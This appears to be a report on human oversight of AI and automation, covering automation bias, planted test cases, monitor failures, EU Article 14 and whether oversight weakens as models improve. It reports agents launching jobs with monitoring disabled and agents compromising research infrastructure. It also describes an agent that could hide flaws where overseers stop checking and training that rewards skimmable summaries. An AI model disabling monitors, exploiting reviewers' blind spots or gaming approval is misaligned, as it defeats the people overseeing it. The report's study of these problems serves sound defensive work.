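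Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of it and found a modest improvement in safety, of about 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). An average person using adaptive automation would therefore do better than about 62 per cent of people without it. However, "safety" included situation awareness as well as catching and recovering from failures. The studies also compared adaptive automation with either fixed automation or fully manual work, so the average doesn't isolate the benefit of handing work back to people.

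People reported a lower workload with adaptive automation (by 0.50 standard deviations). Systems helped most when they switched control in response to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, and least when they waited for performance to drop. A switch can also leave operators unsure whether they or the machine are in charge, and they will not do a task they think the machine is still doing.

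There is very little evidence that adaptive automation preserves skill. None of the 35 studies measured skill over the long term. Two tested people on the manual task afterwards, and one found no difference while the other suggested a slight decline. For people who supervise AI agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, but doesn't test either.

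### Letting trainees experience failures

Experiencing a machine's failures in training can make people check it more. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

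The students then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It missed the tenth, and so did 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. The second group had also been checking more, making about 19 requests for information a minute to the first group's 14.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference almost disappeared, with 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the other group missing it. The warned group seems to have learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. Training with failures may therefore matter most for the first real failure, the one supervisors of very reliable machines are least ready for.

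The benefit was also narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, so training would have to cover each important way a machine can fail. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but hard for an AI agent that can fail in ways its developers have not foreseen.

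Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. But checking did not always prevent the mistake. A fifth of the students who accepted the diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

The review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results suggest that training may still help, at least with missed alarms. But the groups were small and were tested on the same day they were trained, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of trouble-free work.

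The closest test with an AI agent comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which programmers received feedback halfway through the experiment. They fixed more silent defects afterwards, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

### Planting known test cases

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs and weapons that they almost never see, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a threat into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn at once whether they caught it, and the airport gets a record of how many each screener misses.

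At one large European airport, screeners missed 12 per cent of these planted threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. If screeners spot these oddities instead of the threats, their recorded results will overstate their skill. To measure the effect, the researchers showed images from the airport to 83 of its screeners. They estimated that without the misaligned threats the miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7, so the distortion was small.

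The rate at which screeners miss real threats is harder to establish. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 per cent. That figure comes from a different setting, so it doesn't contradict the 12 per cent, but it is a reason not to assume that screeners perform as well on everything else as they do on planted images.

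Some laboratory evidence supports planting cases. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In a hospital, that could mean more healthy patients having needless tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, where two people check the same images. Planting cases could still be worthwhile if it takes less work than a second reader.

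Airports also limit how long screeners work without a break. The EU allows 20 minutes of continuous screening, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer planted threats after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2 per cent, but the decline then accelerated. Breaks can restore some of the lost performance, but airports need more staff to cover them.

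Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making a machine fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Planted threats in X-ray screening partly avoid this problem, since the machine has not failed and the screener soon learns that the threat was a test. Employers could likewise plant errors in an AI's work and tell reviewers straight away whether they caught them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors.

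Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 changes a week from an AI agent, and one has a serious defect. Planting ten more defective changes raises their share from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. If the programmer misses four of the ten, the true miss rate could be from 12 to 74 per cent. After ten weeks at the same rate, with 40 misses out of 100, the range narrows to between 30 and 50 per cent. The employer must also keep all the planted defects out of the finished software.

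Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that planted cases can measure how well people supervise an agent, but not that planting them regularly would improve supervision. Employers could instead watch for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, but a quick reviewer may just be experienced. Employers could also use any such record to monitor staff, who may then work to improve the figures rather than the reviews.

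### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers who reach their own conclusion first can compare it with the machine's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance, but people disliked the ones that reduced it most. An employer who chooses software based on staff preferences may therefore get the version that leads to more mistakes.

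The X-ray experiment described earlier, in which wrong advice did fairly little harm, fits the idea. But every participant gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much harm the advice would have done otherwise.

Forming a judgment before seeing the machine's answer takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. A radiologist can form an opinion about an image fairly quickly, but a programmer who wrote the whole program before looking at the agent's version would not need the agent.

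An easier version would be to write down beforehand what a correct result must do. A programmer who had noted that a charge and an equal refund must cancel out would have had a test for the silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me*. That experiment did not require programmers to do this, so the idea is plausible but untested.

### Displays that show what the system is doing

Operators need to see what a machine is doing and what it is supposed to be doing. Bainbridge suggested showing target values beside the actual ones, but she noted that operators won't look at the display if the machine almost never fails, and that a computer that has the target values could do the comparison itself. She also suspected that people might learn little from a display so clear that they never had to think.

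A good display can still help once something has gone wrong, as the extra display of aircraft heights did in the air traffic control experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues. That display gave people information they could use to judge the aid's advice.

Explanations written by an AI may not keep supervisors alert and able to intervene. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Later research found the same with language models. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. A useful display for an AI agent would therefore show evidence, such as changed lines of code and test results, as well as the agent's account of what it did.

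People also need a manageable amount to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted a display that showed more about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. These were workshops about what people wanted, so they don't show whether such a display would help them catch more errors. A reviewer who looks only where the AI usually goes wrong may also miss a new kind of mistake.

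### What the EU asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. These include some systems used in hiring, education and medicine. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the article is meant to deal with risks that remain after technical safeguards. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

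Under the original Act, these duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules like these ask people to do what they generally cannot do. He thought the rules could therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to use. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an overseer is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them each time they make a decision.

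The criticism applies most strongly to the duty to be aware of automation bias. The students in the spacecraft experiment knew their aid could fail, yet 80 per cent of those who had only been warned missed its first failure. Some clinicians also followed wrong advice from an AI after being told it was unreliable. Awareness may help somewhat, but an organisation that relied on it would have little reason to expect its overseers to catch many errors.

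Other parts of Article 14 are more useful. The stop button it requires helps when a failure is obvious, and good information about a system's limits can show people where to look. But a law can't keep a tired reviewer attentive. In the account that Faas and colleagues draw on, an effective overseer needs self-control and the motivation to do the job properly, as well as the power to intervene and enough knowledge.

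Article 14 does not set a minimum share of failures that overseers must catch. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a better test than whether somebody was present. Planted errors could supply some of the evidence for that test. They would also help answer Green's criticism in each workplace, because overseers who catch most of them have at least some of the abilities that the law assumes.

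### Who notices when the monitor fails?

An automated monitor doesn't get bored, so people don't have to stay vigilant over the work it checks. But somebody has to notice when the monitor itself fails, and if it rarely fails, that person has the same trouble staying alert as the operator of a reliable plant.

AI developers now hand much of their checking to such monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) describes systems in which AI monitors flag suspicious actions by AI agents and people deal with what the monitors flag or miss. It warns that a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent, and reports that OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring disabled. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

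Shared blind spots matter because a second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only about 5 per cent of those that it let through. People were therefore least useful where the check had failed, perhaps because those commands showed fewer signs of danger.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing a sample of the cases that a monitor did not flag, to look for problems it missed. This takes a lot of work when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions and flags 20, of which 15 are real problems. A reviewer then examines 500 of the unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong. Even if the reviewer made no mistakes, there could still be as many as about 60 problems among the other unflagged actions, at the usual 95 per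 cent confidence level, so the monitor may have caught anywhere from a fifth of the problems to all of them.

The reviewer in this example has also just looked through 500 actions in which nothing happened, which is close to what Mackworth's volunteers did. Reviewing only flagged cases would be more interesting, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that people who see only rare anomalies may forget what normal behaviour looks like. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary cases helps prevent this, even if it turns up few failures.

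Deliberately causing failures is a quicker way to test a monitor. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and had failures recreated to confirm that the automatic tests would detect them. But people can recreate only the failures they have thought of. The project's checks covered 69 (82 per cent) of the 84 security concerns on a list that others had drawn up independently.

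It should also be obvious when a monitor fails. For example, the monitor could send a regular signal while it is working, and the agent could stop if the signal stops. This would detect a monitor that has been switched off, but not one that is running and has missed something.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has planted failures in records of real agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the work after the monitors do. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many of the missed failures those people would catch.

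## Does oversight of AI weaken as AI becomes more capable?

People at leading AI companies now read less of what AI produces, and some say so openly. But this doesn't show that more capable AI makes people worse at catching its failures. Much of the drop in reading comes from the amount of output rather than from trust, and better models get harder work, so they may still fail often enough to keep people alert. The argument that oversight weakens as AI becomes more capable is strongest for failures that are rare, impossible to undo and unlike the everyday ones.

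### The argument

The argument that capable AI weakens its own oversight has five premises:

1. More capable AI fails less often on ordinary work.
2. When failures become rarer, people check less.
3. People who are less involved in the work lose skill and no longer know what the AI is doing.
4. Because the work is going well, people give the AI more autonomy.
5. The failures that remain are rarer, harder to see and more costly.

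If all five are true, people will be least able to catch failures when the failures matter most. The total number of uncaught failures might still fall, because it also depends on how often the AI fails.

The strongest recent case that oversight weakens is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), by Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of Data & Society. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, following a long plan and foreseeing what could go wrong. This takes scepticism and a habit of looking for evidence, and people get less practice at both when an agent does the work. Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and output, and do little to help the people overseeing them.

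Much of the evidence that oversight weakens as AI becomes more capable comes from people who used AI rather than supervised it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is weak evidence of whether they would catch an agent's mistake. Other evidence comes from programmers describing their own boredom and distance from the code. None of it compares supervisors of a more capable AI with supervisors of a less capable one.

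Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still running. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These arguments explain why supervising agents is harder, but they don't show that people can't learn to do it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so they may already have learned some of this skill.

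### When approvals become training data

The most original part of their case is that training could weaken oversight further. Developers commonly train models on people's feedback, and may judge agents partly by how often users approve their actions. A tired overseer approves quickly. If the developer counts this as a success, training will favour whatever gets quick approval, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve the next plan without thinking.

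Suppose one in ten of an AI agent's plans has a serious flaw. Overseers who get detailed plans find the flaws and approve only 90 per cent, while those who get short summaries can't see the flaws and approve everything. A developer who trains the agent to win approval will therefore teach it to write short summaries, and overseers will stop catching the flaws even though the plans are as flawed as before.

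Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this a potential loop and cite no measurement of it in a working product. The loop would be weaker in programming, where developers can also train agents on whether the code passes tests, although tests miss silent defects. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was.

They also describe a risk that no autopilot poses. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could confine its problems to those areas, so its record would look best where people had stopped checking.

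### Better models get harder work

A more capable model can fail more often than its predecessor if it is given harder work. Suppose a programmer gives an agent 90 easy jobs and ten hard ones. It fails at 5 per cent of the easy jobs and half of the hard ones, so between nine and ten jobs go wrong. A new model halves both failure rates, but the programmer starts giving it 50 easy jobs and 50 hard ones, and about 14 go wrong. The programmer now sees more failures and has more reason to check the model's work.

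OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents used by the company's own researchers generally succeeded more often at tasks of a given length between January and July 2026, while the researchers gave them longer and higher-level tasks. Supervisors still had plenty to do, since people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These figures don't show whether the overall failure rate rose or fell.

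Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Supervising a system that falls short in about a quarter of sessions is very different from supervising one that fails once in 10 million hours.

The success rate may also overstate how well Claude performed. An AI judge counted a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so the rate would also have risen if staff had become less watchful and corrected Claude less.

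The first premise fits better where the work stays the same. If a clinic uses AI to write up appointments, the appointments won't get harder when the model improves, so its doctors will see fewer mistakes with each upgrade. Even where failures are common, the dangerous ones may be rare. A programmer who corrects an agent's code every day may never have seen the agent delete a database. The students in the spacecraft experiment learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail.

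### A record that soon goes out of date

The operators Bainbridge described supervised machines that did a fixed job. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes such automation as following set rules to predictable results, whereas newer systems derive their decisions from data in ways that people often can't follow. An airliner's autopilot has a narrow task, regulators certify it, and it changes slowly. An AI model might draft a contract and edit a database on the same day, and a different model may do both jobs a month later.

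*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) marks nine dates between 5 February and 1 September 2026 on which Anthropic released new models, an average of 26 days apart. In the earlier example, the worker who checked invoices needed about 180 checks without finding an error to be confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. That would take 36 days at five checks a day. If every release replaced the worker's model, the record of checks would be out of date before it was long enough to rely on.

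Frequent replacement of AI models could make oversight better or worse. People may check each new model afresh, and the change might keep them alert, as the automation's alternating reliability did in the 1993 flight simulation. Or they may trust the new model only because the old one worked. Few of the experiments on complacency lasted long enough to show which is more common.

Supervisors of some older systems must also prove that they understand those systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that nuclear operators need certification, but for engineered systems whose principles people understand well. Nobody can yet predict how an AI model will behave by reading its code. US bank regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their 2026 guidance on managing model risk, describing them as "novel and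 rapidly evolving".

A good record also covers only the conditions under which it was collected. Ten thousand file edits without a serious failure don't show what an agent will do when it first gets access to customers' bank accounts. Older automation can also meet conditions its designers did not expect, but the designers can at least restrict where people use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that nobody can test an agent on every possible sequence of actions, because it is meant to handle tasks that nobody has specified.

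*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes one way a good record can mislead. Models given a narrow task left out safety-critical signs that they could otherwise report. A model asked only to measure a broken rib, for instance, might not mention a shadow on the lung. Hundreds of accurate measurements would not reveal the omission to the doctor. The paper predicts that people who trust such a model will not find what it leaves out, but bases this prediction on earlier research into complacency and automation bias.

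### Checkers with the same blind spots

Failures are also harder to catch if the checker struggles with the same cases as the AI. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this. For each job, let b be the chance that the AI introduces a flaw, and t the chance that the checker would miss it. Then, provided that luck on one side doesn't affect luck on the other within the same job:

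share of jobs with an uncaught flaw = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance measures how much b and t rise and fall together. It is positive when the checker tends to make mistakes on the same jobs as the AI.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 pieces of code, of which 900 are routine and 100 are difficult. It gets 1 per cent of the routine pieces wrong, and the checker misses 10 per cent of those flaws. It gets 20 per cent of the difficult pieces wrong, and the checker misses 80 per cent of those flaws. Averaged over all the code, the AI's error rate (b) is 2.9 per cent and the checker's miss rate (t) is 17 per cent. Multiplying these averages predicts about five uncaught flaws, but the true number is about 17. An employer who planted errors evenly across all the code would conclude that the checker misses 17 per cent of flaws, but the checker misses 58 per cent of the flaws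 the AI makes.

This problem is older than AI. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Two AI models may have even more in common, because they may have learned from much of the same material. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

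If that continues, a second AI will be a less independent check with each generation. The total number of uncaught flaws could still fall, because both models also make fewer errors. Nobody has measured how often models fail together when the same family writes, defends and tests software. Ghanem also notes that other kinds of check, such as mathematical proof, can restore independence for the faults they cover. A human checker may not restore it, because someone who reads the AI's verdict first no longer judges independently.

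### What developers still read

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced an AI reviewer for proposed code changes and said the reviewer would not approve them, because "that's still a human call". By October, the team that builds Claude Code was using an automatic classifier to decide whether a change needed approval from two people, one or none. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) explains that the team had moved most of the reading to machines. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, but for most changes the team wants at most one person involved, who can be the author of the change.

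These accounts, and figures that Bodkin and colleagues collected, give a picture of how developers divided the work in 2026:

| Where | Work done by AI | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team, October | Writes about 90% of the code | Approve changes that the classifier or a fixed rule sends to them |
| Anthropic's research and development, August | "Leads" 26% of the work, completing most of a task from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve |
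| OpenAI's research organisation, mid-August | 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday | Set priorities, judge ideas and results, decide whether to scale up, pause or release |

People can approve a change without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the name roon, thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These accounts fit the third premise, but they come from a few individuals, and nobody has tested what they could still do.

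The Claude Code team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That was probably true of many large programs before AI. It matters more whether somebody understands each part. Wang notes that code review is meant to find faults and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. An AI reviewer can take over finding faults, but the team doesn't learn about the code when an AI reviews it for them.

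Other companies report similar changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the agents had written, and only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey, which was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, measured confidence rather than understanding, and confidence was a poor guide in the experiment with programmers and silent defects.

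### Fewer readers, fewer failures?

Reading less code can be part of a better system of checks. Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, and the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 per cent. Before a person sees a change, Claude runs tests, and other agents look for bugs and security problems. After approval, the team releases changes gradually and can switch many of them off quickly.

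This is the best example of supervisors changing their method instead of withdrawing, but reverts are an incomplete measure of failure. The team can revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, and it can fix some problems or switch off a feature instead of reverting. The number of reverts may not have fallen, even though the share did. If the team reverted 50 of 1,000 changes before, then doubling the changes and cutting the share by 40 per cent would give 60 reverts out of 2,000. The team also watches the rate of incidents, which should reveal some of the faults that its own checks miss.

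Human review was not very thorough to begin with. Anthropic said in March that many code changes got a skim rather than a deep read. Only 16 per cent had received substantive comments before the company introduced its AI reviewer, compared with 54 per cent afterwards. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which people had let through.

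All these figures come from a company that sells both the coding agent and the reviewer. They make it plausible that less human reading has coincided with fewer uncaught failures per change. Establishing this would require looking for hidden defects in a sample of the changes that no person read.

### Trust, volume and competition

People may read less of an AI's output because they trust the AI, because they have too much to read, or because their employer wants to move faster. Only the first reason suggests complacency, and even that trust can be justified.

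*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that code review used to keep up because experienced engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. AI writes code much faster than anyone can read it. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). If each change took five minutes to read, reading them all would have required 26 full-time reviewers in May and more than 310 in September. Even reviewers who trusted nothing would have had to skip most changes unless the company hired many more reviewers.

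Bodkin and colleagues found signs of the same pressure in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026. Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 per cent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of reviewed changes fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate where the researchers detected AI use and to 46 per cent where they did not.

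The total number of comments may hardly have changed, despite the sharp fall in comments per line. Someone who submits 2.8 times as much code and gets 46 per cent as many comments per line receives about 30 per cent more comments than before. For contributors with detected AI use, the same calculation gives an increase of about 9 per cent. These estimates are rough because they combine a median for contributors with an average across projects, but they suggest that reviewers were spreading a similar effort over much more code.

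The share of changes that got any human review also stayed fairly steady. It remained at about 80 per cent for changes without detected AI use and was typically eight percentage points lower for those with it. But the share fell for accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and later less than 30 per cent, or about 40 per cent among projects that were active throughout.

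AI can weaken oversight without becoming more reliable, because a fast agent produces more than people can read even if it makes many mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues expect this volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI's work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Capable AI may therefore weaken oversight even if reviewers never develop the habit of inattention that researchers after Bainbridge studied.

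Competition gives employers a reason to let reviewers read less of what AI agents produce. A company that slowed its agents to the speed of its reviewers would fall behind rivals that did not. Anthropic writes that companies must make decisions about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures", and that one developer pausing alone would achieve much less than several pausing together. Calling reviewers complacent would be misleading if their employer had decided that they should read less.

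An experiment could separate these causes by giving reviewers equal amounts of work from a more reliable and a less reliable agent, then varying the amount of work from a single agent. If reviewers still skimmed the more reliable agent's work when they had plenty of time, trust would be the likelier explanation. The causes are hard to separate using companies' records, because better models have arrived together with more output and stronger competition.

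### When the first failure cannot be undone

People's attention often recovers after a failure they can see and survive. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects right after a visible failure. Most of the students who had only been warned about the spacecraft aid missed its first failure, but most of them caught the next one.

Organisations can respond in the same way. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company expanded its monitoring and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered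 more evidence that its safeguards worked.

Becoming careful after the first serious failure helps much less if that failure can't be undone. Suppose an agent has a serious failure once in 1,000 tasks, and careful supervision would prevent 99 of every 100 such failures. People supervise it carelessly until one happens, then become careful. If they can recover from the first failure, they can expect about 1.1 failures over 10,000 tasks, compared with ten if they never become careful. But if the first failure would destroy the only copy of the company's records, the company is almost certain to lose them within 10,000 tasks, whereas careful supervision from the start would cut that risk to about 10 per cent.

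The aviation industry learned much of what it knows from crashes. The harm to the people on board was irreversible, but the industry survived and could change its aircraft and training. Some AI failures allow the same kind of learning. If an agent leaks one customer's medical history, nobody can make it private again, but the company can protect its other customers. Learning from failure is least useful when the failure is so large that there is little left to protect.

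People might learn the right lesson from smaller failures before a serious one happens, but only if the failures are similar enough. Years of correcting an agent's faulty code may not prepare anyone for an agent that copies confidential files. People also can't learn from failures that stay hidden, even if the damage could be repaired. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in AI-written research can end up in newly trained models, where they are expensive to fix and may be impossible to detect.

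People can sometimes act before a failure, however. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model further because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction, so researchers shifted to other models but used almost as much computing power in total.
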